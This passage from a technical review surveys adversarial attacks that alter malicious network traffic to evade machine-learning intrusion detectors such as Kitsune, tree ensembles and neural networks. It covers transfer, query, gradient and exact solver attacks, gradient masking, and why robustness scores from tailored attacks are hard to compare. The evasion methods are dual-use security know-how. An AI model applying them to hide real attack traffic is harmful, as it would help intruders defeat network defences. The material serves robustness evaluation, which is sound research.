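The main target was Kitsune, a detector from 2018 that computes features for each packet. Its classifier, KitNET, is a group of autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce normal feature rows. Rows they reproduce badly count as suspicious. Han and colleagues measured the percentage of previously caught malicious traffic that went undetected after the attacker altered it. The table gives this percentage when the attacker could add up to one packet for every two original ones and take up to five times as long.

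| Malicious traffic | All features known | 75% known | 50% known | None known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | 99 | 99 | 99 | 83 |
| Fuzzing (malformed inputs that look for faults) | 99 | 98 | 99 | 83 |
| Port scan | 98 | 77 | 73 | 36 |
| Flood using SSDP, a device-discovery protocol | 79 | 83 | 69 | 53 |
| Password guessing | 72 | 60 | 52 | 50 |
| DDoS | 56 | 50 | 41 | 33 |

An attacker who knew none of the features could still hide most of the botnet and fuzzing traffic, but evasion for port scans was 62 points lower than for an attacker who knew them. Han and colleagues prefer to measure how far the detector's score fell, and write that lack of feature knowledge reduced this fall by no more than 20%. In their own figures for port scans, however, the fall shrank from 55% to 26%, a difference of 28 points.

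The fall in score can be a misleading measure of evasion. For DDoS traffic, scores fell by 99.99% at every level of attacker knowledge, yet the detector still caught at least 44% of the traffic. The original scores were so far above the detection threshold that even a ten-thousandth of one could exceed it.

A smaller budget, which allowed at most one added packet for every five and twice the original duration, reduced evasion by 20 to 30 points in most cases. To see what the surrogate contributed, the researchers ran the same search as a mimicry attack, with ordinary benign rows as its goal. Using the surrogate's rows instead usually raised evasion by 10 to 20 points, and by over 90 points for fuzzing. Mimicry alone often hid much of the attack traffic, though in some cases it hid almost none.

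Han and colleagues replayed the altered traffic in a test network to check that the attacks still worked. The botnet scan found the same eight devices as before, and the port scan found the same three open ports. But evasion slowed most of the attacks. The port scan took 27 seconds instead of 7, and the DDoS attack lost 36% of its bandwidth. The researchers couldn't measure whether the weaker DDoS attack would still overwhelm its victim. They also couldn't see whether password guessing would succeed, because they didn't know the server's password, but the altered traffic contained all 60 original attempts.

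#### Results on other detectors

The researchers then tried the attack on six classifiers, using either Kitsune's packet-level features or features that summarize whole flows. The attacker again knew all the features. The table shows the percentage of previously caught traffic that evaded each detector.

| Classifier | Packet features, botnet | Packet features, DDoS | Flow features, botnet | Flow features, DDoS |
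|---|---|---|---|---|
| KitNET | 99 | 56 | 39 | 32 |
| Logistic regression | 55 | 71 | 41 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 60 | 70 | 31 | 36 |
| Support vector machine | 40 | 80 | 85 | 41 |
| Multilayer perceptron (a basic neural network) | 45 | 51 | 39 | 50 |
| Isolation forest | 34 | 18 | 37 | 26 |

With packet features, KitNET had the second-highest F1 score on unaltered botnet traffic, 0.95 compared with 0.97 for the multilayer perceptron. The F1 score combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. KitNET also had by far the highest evasion rate, so a detector's accuracy on ordinary test traffic did not predict how well it would resist attack. Han and colleagues suggest that KitNET's design was partly responsible. It sorts features into groups, and the 10% of features that the attack exploited most affected more than half of those groups.

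They also conclude from the botnet results that traditional models are more robust than deep neural networks, but the table only weakly supports this. With packet features, the multilayer perceptron did better than logistic regression and the decision tree on both kinds of traffic. With flow features, the support vector machine, a traditional model, was the easiest detector of botnet traffic to evade.

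The evidence for relative robustness is stronger for isolation forest, which splits the data at random and treats a row as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. It had the lowest evasion rate in three of the four columns, and the decision tree had the lowest in the fourth. Detectors using flow features were also harder to evade on average, though these features made the support vector machine far more vulnerable on botnet traffic. All of these results cover two kinds of traffic and date from 2020, so they describe the detectors and attack tools of that time.

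As a defence, Han and colleagues removed a fifth of Kitsune's features, those their attack had exploited most. In most cases this reduced evasion by more than 50%, while the F1 score changed by no more than 5%. Retraining the classifier on altered feature rows helped much less. But they used the same attack to choose the features and to measure the improvement, and a different attack might exploit other features. Their attack also doesn't work against detectors that inspect packet contents as well.

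### Searching with queries

A query attack needs no surrogate, because the attacker tests changes on the target. The attacker's options depend on whether the target returns a score or only a label.

#### With scores

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, one of the simplest searches that use scores, for image classifiers. The attacker starts with an input, its correct label, a list of directions in which the input can move, and a step size ε. They pick a direction at random and try a step forwards or backwards along it, keeping the step if it lowers the target's confidence in the correct label. They repeat this with unused directions until the predicted label changes or the directions run out.

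For a feature row, the simplest choice is to make every feature a direction of its own, as Zaro's query attack does. Each feature then moves by at most ε, which fits the usual perturbation budget. The directions are at right angles, so the squared lengths of the steps add up. As *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) notes, the total change δ after *T* steps satisfies

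‖δ‖² ≤ *T*ε².

For example, 25 steps of 0.1 give a total change of at most 0.5.

The two invented detectors show how the result of such a search depends on the target. Suppose the attacker starts from the original flow, with rate 6 and size 6, and tries steps of 4, beginning with the rate. Against detector A, lowering the rate to 2 brings the score from 18 to 10, which ends the search. Against detector B, the same step brings the score only to 14, so the attacker also lowers the size to 2, which brings the score to 6. The flow made for B evades both detectors, but the flow made for A evades only A.

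A search like this can get stuck when no single step lowers the score, even if two steps together would. This is more likely with tree ensembles, because their scores have flat stretches. *Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (2020) suggests that getting stuck also explains why query and transfer attacks often fail when used alone. Its attack on image classifiers alternates between the two methods, which raised the success rate and reduced the number of queries.

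Han and colleagues compared their transfer attack with a score-guided search that made similar changes to traffic. They call this search "white-box" because its designers assumed full knowledge of the detector, but in the test it used only the target's output. The search did worse than the transfer attack against every detector, especially isolation forest with packet features, where it hid 0.5% of the botnet traffic and the transfer attack hid 34%. The search had no gradual score to follow when it targeted isolation forest, whereas the transfer attack always had one from its surrogate. An evaluator who used only the search would have concluded that isolation forest was almost impossible to evade.

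#### With labels only

When the target returns only a label, an attacker can search along the decision boundary, where even a small change to the input can flip the label. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) presents an attack of this kind, which needs the original input and the target's labels.

1. **Find a starting point.** The attacker adds random noise to the original until the target labels it benign, as *Back in Black* (2021) describes. This version usually differs a lot from the original.
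2. **Move to the boundary.** The attacker tests the point halfway between the two versions and keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten such queries reduce the interval to about a thousandth of its length.
3. **Estimate a direction.** From the boundary, the attacker tries *B* small random steps *u*<sub>1</sub>, …, *u*<sub>*B*</sub> and records *y*<sub>*b*</sub> = +1 if the label is benign and −1 if it is malicious. The average of *y*<sub>*b*</sub>*u*<sub>*b*</sub> points roughly towards the benign side.
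4. **Step and repeat.** The attacker moves in that direction, then returns to the boundary by halving the distance to the original again. Over many rounds, the altered input gets closer to the original while keeping its benign label.

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems and Defense Mechanisms*, Zhang, Costa-Pérez and Patras tested HopSkipJump and four other query attacks on three neural-network detectors. They used 50,000 malicious flows and let the attacks change 22 features by at most 20% each. HopSkipJump succeeded on 36% of the flows against a multilayer perceptron, 20% against a convolutional network, and 36% against a network that also processes features as a sequence. A success took about 54,000 queries on average.

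Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than several other label-only attacks. On network traffic, however, a simpler attack called Pointwise had about the same success rate as HopSkipJump with only 357 queries per success. Pointwise adds noise until the label changes, then restores features to their original values one at a time wherever the label stays benign. This may suit traffic better than images because traffic has so few features.

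Even 357 queries is far more than the few dozen that the 2021 framework team considered acceptable. The averages also leave out queries spent on flows that never evaded detection. The researchers assume that the attacker can tell from a reply, or the lack of one, whether a flow got through, so their results apply to detectors that block traffic. They also propose blocking senders who send a long series of similar queries.

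The changes were not fully realistic. The attacks altered feature rows rather than real traffic, and the 22 features included the timing of packets from the other end of the connection. An attacker who had to change the traffic itself might succeed less often.

The researchers also tested whether flows made to evade one detector would evade another. Only 22% of the flows that evaded the multilayer perceptron also evaded the convolutional network, compared with 70% in the other direction. The attacks on the perceptron had succeeded for about a third of the 50,000 flows, so only about 7% of all flows would have evaded both. When the researchers ran the same attacks directly on the convolutional network, about 20% of flows evaded it. Testing that network only with the perceptron's flows would therefore have understated its evasion rate almost threefold.

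## Attacks built from one detector's internals

A fully informed attacker has a copy of the detector, including its parameters and threshold, and builds the attack against it. Few real attackers are likely to have this much access. Evaluators still test against them, partly because of an old rule in cryptography and partly because of how robustness scores work.

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system shouldn't depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if an enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system". Only the key stays secret, and users can replace a key that leaks. A detector has nothing quite like a key, because retraining changes its parameters but the new model usually uses the same features and is trained on similar traffic. If a detector works only while nobody has a copy, its owner may not be able to repair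 it after a leak.

The other reason is that every attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, so the most informative attack is the one that leaves the lowest detection rate. An evaluator with a copy of the detector can try more kinds of attack. The resulting score is a worst-case estimate and may be far below the detection rate against attackers who know little about the detector.

### Following a neural network's gradient

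Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a maximization problem. A network's loss *L* measures how far its output is from the correct answer, so a malicious flow with a high loss looks benign to the network. The attacker wants the change δ, within the allowed set *S*, that makes the loss as large as possible:

max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*),

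where θ stands for the network's parameters and *y* for the correct label. The simplest attempt, the fast gradient sign method, calculates the gradient once and moves every feature by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps:

*x*<sup>*k*+1</sup> = Π(*x*<sup>*k*</sup> + α sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub>*L*(θ, *x*<sup>*k*</sup>, *y*))).

The sign keeps only the direction for each feature, up or down, and α is the step size. The projection Π returns any feature outside the allowed range to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 0.2 and steps of 0.05, a feature that starts at 1.0 can reach 1.2 in four steps, and the projection then stops it from going higher. The attacker recalculates the gradient after every step, so a feature can reverse direction if its effect on the loss changes.

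A gradient-based search can stop at a local peak in the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and reached almost the same loss every time. They conjecture that no attacker who relies only on gradients will do much better, though they accept that isolated higher peaks may exist. Their evidence comes from image classifiers, and the conjecture does not cover attackers who search in other ways.

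Attacks on network traffic need additional rules. The attacker leaves features outside their control unchanged, and some evaluators also try to keep the features in each row consistent with one another. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) subtracts a penalty from the loss for every broken relation between features, such as a part that exceeds its total. The gradient then steers the attack towards rows that both evade detection and obey the relations.

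A poorly chosen step size can make an iterative attack weaker than a one-step attack. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network on the intrusion dataset UNSW-NB15 and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3. The average was 0.713 under the one-step attack, 0.761 under ten projected steps of 0.01, and 0.679 under ten projected steps of 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget, whereas ten steps of 0.05 can use all of it. This is a simpler explanation than the one Rajhans and Khawarev give, which is repeated projection.

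### Searching a tree ensemble

Gradients don't help an attacker against decision trees, because a tree's score changes only at thresholds. Suppose a detector consists of one tree and raises an alert when the tree's score is above 0.

| Flow's rate | Flow's size | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | Any | 2 |
| Below 4 | 5 or more | 2 |
| Below 4 | Below 5 | −3 |

A malicious flow has rate 6 and size 6. A slight change to either feature leaves the score at 2, so the gradient is zero and can't be used to locate the thresholds. But an attacker with a copy of the tree can read the thresholds directly. Only a few values are worth trying, because all values between two neighbouring thresholds give the same score.

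Zaro used this fact in a search over thresholds. For each controllable feature, the program takes up to 24 thresholds within the budget, tries values just below and just above each one as well as both ends of the allowed range, and keeps the value with the lowest score. It goes through all the features three times. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) found a faster way to choose the best single change in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. Their program follows only the routes through each tree that require at most one altered feature, instead of running the whole ensemble on every candidate value.

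Both searches change one feature at a time, so they can get stuck the same way a query attack can. In the invented tree, lowering only the rate or only the size leaves the score at 2, but lowering both brings it to −3.

#### Solving the problem exactly

Kantchelian and colleagues also showed how to find the smallest evasive change exactly, by writing the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For the invented tree, let *p*<sub>r</sub> be 1 if the rate is below 4 and 0 otherwise, and let *p*<sub>s</sub> do the same for a size below 5. Let *l*<sub>1</sub>, *l*<sub>2</sub> and *l*<sub>3</sub> show which leaf, or end point, the flow reaches, with scores −3, 2 and 2. An evasive flow must satisfy

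*l*<sub>1</sub> + *l*<sub>2</sub> + *l*<sub>3</sub> = 1,

*l*<sub>1</sub> + *l*<sub>2</sub> = *p*<sub>r</sub>,

*l*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>s</sub> ≤ 1 − *l*<sub>2</sub>,

−3*l*<sub>1</sub> + 2*l*<sub>2</sub> + 2*l*<sub>3</sub> ≤ 0.

The top line sends the flow to exactly one leaf, the middle two make that leaf match the test results, and the bottom line requires a score that raises no alert. Only *l*<sub>1</sub> = 1 satisfies these constraints, so both tests must be true. The rate must fall by just over 2 and the size by just over 1. A solver that minimizes the largest change to any feature would return a value just over 2.

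If the budget is 1.5, the rate can't fall below 4, *p*<sub>r</sub> has to be 0, and the program has no solution. This proves that no permitted change evades the detector. A failed gradient or query attack can't prove that, so *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) treats an attacker who uses this method as the strongest white-box adversary for trees.

A real ensemble needs such variables for every tree, and the last line adds the scores of all the chosen leaves. Further inequalities keep the trees consistent with each other by requiring, for example, that a rate below 4 also count as below 7. Evaluators can also add rules about the features, such as allowing only one of several protocol indicators to equal 1.

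The difficulty is computing time. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that even deciding whether any input would get a certain label from a tree ensemble is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Ordinary models were still manageable. On a test that separated handwritten 2s from 6s, boosted trees and a random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of images, yet they could be fooled with smaller changes than any other model, under all four measures of change. For two of the other models, the researchers had only the smallest change they could find, which may overstate how hard those models were to fool. But the trees also did worse than the models for which the researchers could compute the smallest change exactly.

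They then trained a new boosted model on more than 11 million altered images, and the solver hadn't finished running on it after a day. The new model was much harder to fool than the original when the attacker tried to change as few pixels as possible, but easier to fool under the other three measures.

### When gradients mislead

A gradient attack can fail even though evasive inputs exist within the budget, a problem called gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence can cause it. The defence may include a step with no usable derivative, add randomness so that a single gradient calculation doesn't reflect the average behaviour, or chain so many calculations that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference,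 mostly for image classifiers, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. New attacks designed to get around the masking broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

They also list behaviour that should make an evaluator suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the change still fails on some inputs.
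- Random sampling finds evasive inputs that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Some of these warnings can have causes other than masking. The iterative attack with steps of 0.01 would have triggered the one-step warning, although the problem was the attack's settings, not the network. A clean result doesn't prove that masking is absent either. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to treating the list as a sufficient test.

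Tree ensembles cause a similar problem for attacks that estimate a gradient from the detector's scores. Rajhans and Khawarev compared one such attack, ZOO, with Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help. The table gives the detector's average accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, so a lower number means a more effective attack.

| Dataset | Forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Forest, Square Attack | XGBoost, Square Attack |
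|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 0.915 | 0.980 | 0.793 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.806 | 0.886 | 0.184 | 0.299 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.679 | 0.973 | 0.482 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.654 | 0.997 | 0.492 | 0.438 |

XGBoost looks more robust than the random forest on every dataset under ZOO, but under random search it is far less robust on phishing addresses and slightly less robust on two of the traffic datasets. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps on phishing addresses did not change XGBoost's result, because the small changes ZOO tests rarely cross a threshold. These results are not evasion rates, because they include benign inputs that the attacks turned into false alarms and because the attacks could change any feature without keeping the row consistent.

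Neural networks can produce the same pattern. One of the networks that Simonetto and colleagues tested caught 95.1% of botnet samples. Two gradient attacks didn't lower that rate, but an evolutionary search that used only the network's output lowered it to 40.8%. Masking may not be the whole explanation, because the dataset has 360 rules linking its features, and an altered row that broke any of them counted as a failed attack. The gradient attacks may have found evasive rows that weren't valid.

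The researchers solved this by running the faster gradient attacks first and using the slower search only on the inputs on which those failed. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) adopted this combination as the standard attack in its benchmark of more than 200 neural models. On the same botnet data, one network's accuracy stayed at 95.3% under attack, while another's fell from 96.0% to 0.0%.

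### Four detectors under the same attacks

Zaro's study applies most of these methods to the same detectors: a random forest, XGBoost, a convolutional network and a transformer. It uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of five days of recorded traffic. Zaro removed 384,774 flows, nearly all duplicates, which left about 1.7 million. The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features, mainly the size and timing of their own packets and totals that depend on them. The server's replies and the protocol flags stayed fixed.

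Every detector caught at least 99.9% of unaltered attack flows at a 1% false-positive rate. The next table shows the detection rates that remained at the largest budget, 0.5, averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The surrogate for the transferred attack was a separate neural network.

| Attack | Flows per run | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
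| Random changes | 14,642 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Projected gradient on the surrogate | 14,642 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |
| Projected gradient on the target | 14,642 | – | – | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| Query attack | 2,253 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |
| Threshold search | 1,032 | 99.3% | 99.2% | – | – |
| Exact search | Up to 200 per attack type | 98.8–99.3% | 99.3–99.7% | – | – |

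The transferred attack did not reveal most of the networks' weakness. Random changes of the same size did little harm to either network, so the damage came from the direction of the changes.

The query attack was more effective than the gradient attack, although it needed less knowledge of the detector. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, but there are other possible explanations. Zaro ran only ten gradient steps, and more steps or several starting points might have found more evasions. The samples also differed, which may explain some of the gap. Botnet and web attacks, on which the networks were least robust, made up about 11% of the flows in the query test and under 2% in the gradient test. The botnet result from Simonetto and colleagues is clearer evidence that more knowledge doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

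The trees kept higher detection rates than the networks under every attack. This ordering is unusually secure because the exact search found the lowest detection rates that any attack within the same rules could force on the trees. The networks' rates come from attacks that could still be improved, so a better attack could only widen the gap.

The exact search's results are given as ranges because the solver reached no usable answer on some flows. Across all runs at budgets of 0.2 and 0.5, it found 55 evasions and left 49 flows undecided. The results are also slightly inconsistent at a budget of 0.2, where the threshold search left XGBoost with 99.7% detection, below the 100.0% that the exact search certified. This can't happen if both searches cover the same flows, follow the same rules and count results in the same way, so the last decimal of these figures is not very reliable.

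Zaro hadn't expected the trees to do so well and suggests, without having tested it, that many of their splits use features the attacker couldn't change. In the handwritten digits, the attacker could change every pixel. In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, the attack could alter all 30 features, including an encoded flow identifier and a timestamp, which Zaro had removed. The random forest lost 73 percentage points of accuracy at a budget of only 0.01, while the neural network kept 95.5% accuracy. This gives some further support to Zaro's explanation, but the two studies differ in other ways too, so neither settles whether trees are generally more robust than networks.

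Depending on the attack and budget, 74% to 93% of the altered rows in Zaro's main test broke a basic relation between features, such as the one between total bytes, duration and data rate. Zaro therefore repeated most of the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. Under the query attack at the largest budget, detection changed from 18.7% to 20.7% for the convolutional network and from 66.7% to 65.6% for the transformer. The inconsistent rows had not made the attack look much stronger than it was, at least for the relations that Zaro checked.

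### Robustness and attacks the detector has never seen

Zaro had planned to use altered flows as a substitute for new kinds of attack. To check this substitute, Zaro retrained the detectors without one family of attacks, such as port scans, and measured how many flows of that family they caught. The two tests gave very different results, and the difference became the subject of the paper.

| Detector | Lowest detection of altered known attacks, budget up to 0.2 | Average detection of unseen families |
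|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

An altered flow stays close to an attack the detector knows, while a new family may not resemble anything in the training data. All four detectors caught every unseen DDoS flow, probably because ordinary denial-of-service attacks were still in the training set. When those attacks were also removed, the two networks caught only about 4% of the DDoS flows. Chance also affected the results. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four, although this family had only 221 test flows per run.

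The trees score higher than the networks on both robustness and detection of unseen attacks, but within each group robustness poorly predicts detection. The forest and XGBoost are equally robust, yet the forest caught almost twice as many unseen attacks. The transformer is more robust than the convolutional network but slightly worse on unseen families. With only four detectors, the rank correlation of 0.60 between the two measures could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.21).

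The gap persisted when Zaro trained on earlier traffic and tested on later traffic, and when Zaro used a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Neither check included the transformer. Training on earlier traffic also lowered the convolutional network's robustness from 90.9% to 80.3%. The random split in the main experiment probably overstates the network's robustness, because flows from the same session can end up in both the training and test sets.

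The study still works with feature rows, and even a row that obeys all the checked relations may match no real traffic. Its query attacker could see exact scores and send unlimited queries, which few deployed detectors would allow. Zaro did not test any defences. Training on altered flows might make a detector more robust without helping it catch new kinds of attack.

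## Why scores from tailored attacks are hard to compare

An evaluator can choose between two detectors by running a strong attack on each and picking the one that still catches more, but this is sound only if both attacks come about equally close to the best possible attack on their respective detectors. Tailored attacks often don't meet this condition, because they suit one detector better than another.

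### When the measured order is the true one

If *D*\*(*f*) is detector *f*'s detection rate under the best possible attack and *D*<sub>A</sub>(*f*) its rate under the attack A that the evaluator runs, the search gap is

*g*<sub>A</sub>(*f*) = *D*<sub>A</sub>(*f*) − *D*\*(*f*).

This gap is never negative. Subtracting one detector's measured rate from another's gives

*D*<sub>A</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>) − *D*<sub>A</sub>(*f*<sub>2</sub>) = [*D*\*(*f*<sub>1</sub>) − *D*\*(*f*<sub>2</sub>)] + [*g*<sub>A</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>) − *g*<sub>A</sub>(*f*<sub>2</sub>)].

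The measured difference is therefore the true difference plus the difference between the gaps. If *f*<sub>1</sub> really is more robust, the measurement puts it ahead only when

*g*<sub>A</sub>(*f*<sub>2</sub>) − *g*<sub>A</sub>(*f*<sub>1</sub>) < *D*\*(*f*<sub>1</sub>) − *D*\*(*f*<sub>2</sub>).

Gaps don't change a ranking if they are equal, even when they are large, but unequal gaps can reverse it, as in this invented example, where the search against detector 2 was weaker.

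| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate under the best attack | 60% | 50% |
| Measured rate | 62% | 80% |
| Search gap | 2 points | 30 points |

Detector 2's gap is 28 points larger, while detector 1's true lead is only 10 points, so the measured order is wrong.

An evaluator rarely knows the true rates, but the equation shows that a measured lead is certain to be real if it exceeds the leading detector's gap. In the example, the measured lead is 18 points and the leader's gap is 30, so this condition isn't met. The trailing detector's gap can't reverse the order, because a better attack on that detector would only put it further behind. An evaluator with spare computing time should therefore use it to attack the leading detector.

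*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines the same kind of gap for a model's loss and calls it "obscurity". In one of the paper's comparisons, an image classifier with a defence called PixelDefend got 75% of images right under the attacks from the original evaluations, and a network trained on altered images got 47%. A search that used no exact gradients brought PixelDefend below 10% but barely lowered the other network's score, so PixelDefend's 28-point lead had come from the weakness of the original attacks.

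### What differs between tailored attacks

An evaluator can make many of the conditions equal, but not always their effect.

| Source of difference | What an evaluator can equalize | What can stay unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Access | What the attacker receives, such as parameters or scores | How useful it is against each detector |
| Search method | The program and its settings | How well the method suits each detector |
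| Steps or queries | The number allowed | How close that number comes to the best attack |
| Budget | The cap on each feature and its scale | The effect of the cap if detectors use different features |
| Threshold | The false-positive rate | How far each flow's score lies above the threshold |
| Starting detection rate | The flows included in the comparison | The rate itself |

The value of full access depends on the data as well as the type of detector. *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* compares attackers with different levels of access to detectors for a car's internal network. On the ReCAN dataset, attacks without access to the target were much weaker than white-box attacks, but on the CarHacking dataset, the results were similar at every level of access.

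The effect of the search method is easiest to see when the detector stays the same. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, ran four attacks on one tree ensemble, each on the same 1,000 flows. ZOO changed none of the flows' labels, Boundary Attack changed 9.4%, HopSkipJump 42.9%, and A2PM, an attack suited to tabular data, 89.2%. Boundary Attack and A2PM altered the flows by almost the same reported distance, so the size of the change doesn't explain the difference between those two.

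In one of their results, Boundary Attack changed 9.4% of labels when any wrong label counted as a success, but 10.9% when it aimed only for the benign label. The best possible attack would do at least as well when any wrong label counted, so Boundary Attack's search must have missed some changes that would have worked.

Silva and colleagues combine such results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. The detector scored 65 when they averaged over the attacks and 13 when they used only the most effective ones. The average hides the detector's weakness to the most effective attacks, because adding an attack that fails raises the score.

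Even two implementations of the same attack can score differently. *AttackBench* (2024) compares 102 gradient-based attacks on image classifiers and reports five programming errors in their code. A later summary, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), explains that the benchmark scores an attack by how close it comes to the best result that any tested attack achieved, over a range of budgets. APGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, scored 90.9% with one software library and 26% with another. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues say such differences often come from details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss function.

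The benchmark allows every attack the same number of passes through the network, counting those that calculate gradients as well as those that produce outputs. This prevents an attack from scoring better because it used more computation, but the same number may be enough for one detector and too small for another. One way to check is to run the attack until the detection rate stops falling, as Zaro did by running the query attack on tree ensembles for five passes over the features instead of two. However, the rate may also stop falling because the search is stuck.

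Scores from tailored attacks are hard to compare partly because no one attack is always the strongest. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) recombined the components of well-known white-box attacks into 576 attacks, 568 of them new. They ran these on neural networks trained on seven datasets, including the intrusion datasets NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, and recorded the lowest model accuracy that any attack produced at each budget. No single attack produced the lowest accuracy at every budget.

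The ranking of the attacks also changed with the data, the model, the measure of distance and the weight given to computing time. It was almost identical on the two intrusion datasets when the attack budget limited how much any one feature could change. But on handwritten digits, with a different measure of distance, the ten best attacks on an ordinary network had a median rank of 445 on a network trained to resist attacks. An evaluator who chose an attack for its success on the ordinary network could easily test the hardened one with a much weaker attack.

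*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes bounded attacks, which look for the most damaging change within a size cap, from unbounded attacks, which have no cap and look for the smallest change that fools the model. An unbounded attack can reach a very high success rate by making large changes. To compare the two kinds, an evaluator has to apply the same cap to both and count larger changes as failures.

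#### Choosing the flows to compare

Detectors with the same false-positive rate can have different detection rates before any attack. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, point out that attack success rates are misleading if each model is tested only on the malware it caught, because the samples then differ between models. They compared nine versions of a malware detector, set their thresholds to give the same false-positive rate, and attacked only the programs that all nine had caught.

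This gives every model the same denominator but leaves out the harder cases. Between 54 and 541 programs remained, depending on the month and the threshold. The version with the lowest detection rate largely determined which programs were kept, so adding one poor detector to a comparison can change everyone else's score. An evaluator can avoid this by also reporting the detection rate on all malicious samples.

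### Different attackers for different detectors

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues asked which type of classifier best withstands attack. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.23 million flows from a network of connected devices, and set aside 246,283 for testing. They trained a random forest, an LSTM (a network designed for sequences), and what they call a convolutional network, although it consists of six fully connected layers.

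Each neural network was attacked using its own gradients, once with the one-step method and once with 40 steps of projected gradient descent. The forest has no gradient, so it was tested on the inputs made to fool the convolutional network. The table shows the resulting accuracy.

| Attack | Budget | Convolutional network | LSTM | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
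| One-step | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| One-step | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| One-step | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| Projected gradient | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| Projected gradient | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| Projected gradient | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

The forest was the most accurate model before the attack, but its accuracy fell the most at the smallest budget. Raj and colleagues call this the "False Champion Problem" and blame the sharp thresholds in the forest's trees. They recommend convolutional networks for real deployments.

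The unequal treatment doesn't by itself undermine the forest's poor result. The forest faced inputs made for another model, and the best attack on the forest would leave its score the same or lower. At a budget of 0.01, the convolutional network led by 58.5 points under projected gradient descent, so the order could reverse only if the best possible attack lowered the network's score by more than that again. PixelDefend shows that such gaps exist, but this network's results show no obvious sign of one, since the iterative attack was stronger than the one-step attack and larger budgets did more damage.

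At a budget of 0.1, the three models' accuracies under projected gradient descent are within 1.6 points of each other. This is too close to rank the models without knowing how much lower each accuracy would be under the best possible attack. For the forest, it would be at least 1.4 points lower. Its accuracy rose from 26.6% to 28.0% when the budget doubled from 0.05 to 0.1, although an attack with the larger budget could have reused the changes found with the smaller one.

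The recommendation for early detection relies on the convolutional network's score of 95.5% under the one-step attack at the smallest budget. Projected gradient descent reduced the score to 85.4%, so the one-step score was at least 10 points too high for this network, and at least 16 too high for the LSTM. Raj and colleagues describe the smallest budget as 1% of the feature range, but they scaled the features by their standard deviations, so it is a hundredth of a standard deviation, which is narrower.

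These figures measure accuracy in sorting traffic into twelve classes, not detection rates. Mistaking one kind of attack for another counted as an error, even though it would still raise an alert. Benign flows made up 26.9% of the test set, so a detector that called everything benign would score about the same as the attacked forest. An operator therefore can't tell from the accuracy figures how many attack flows the forest still caught.

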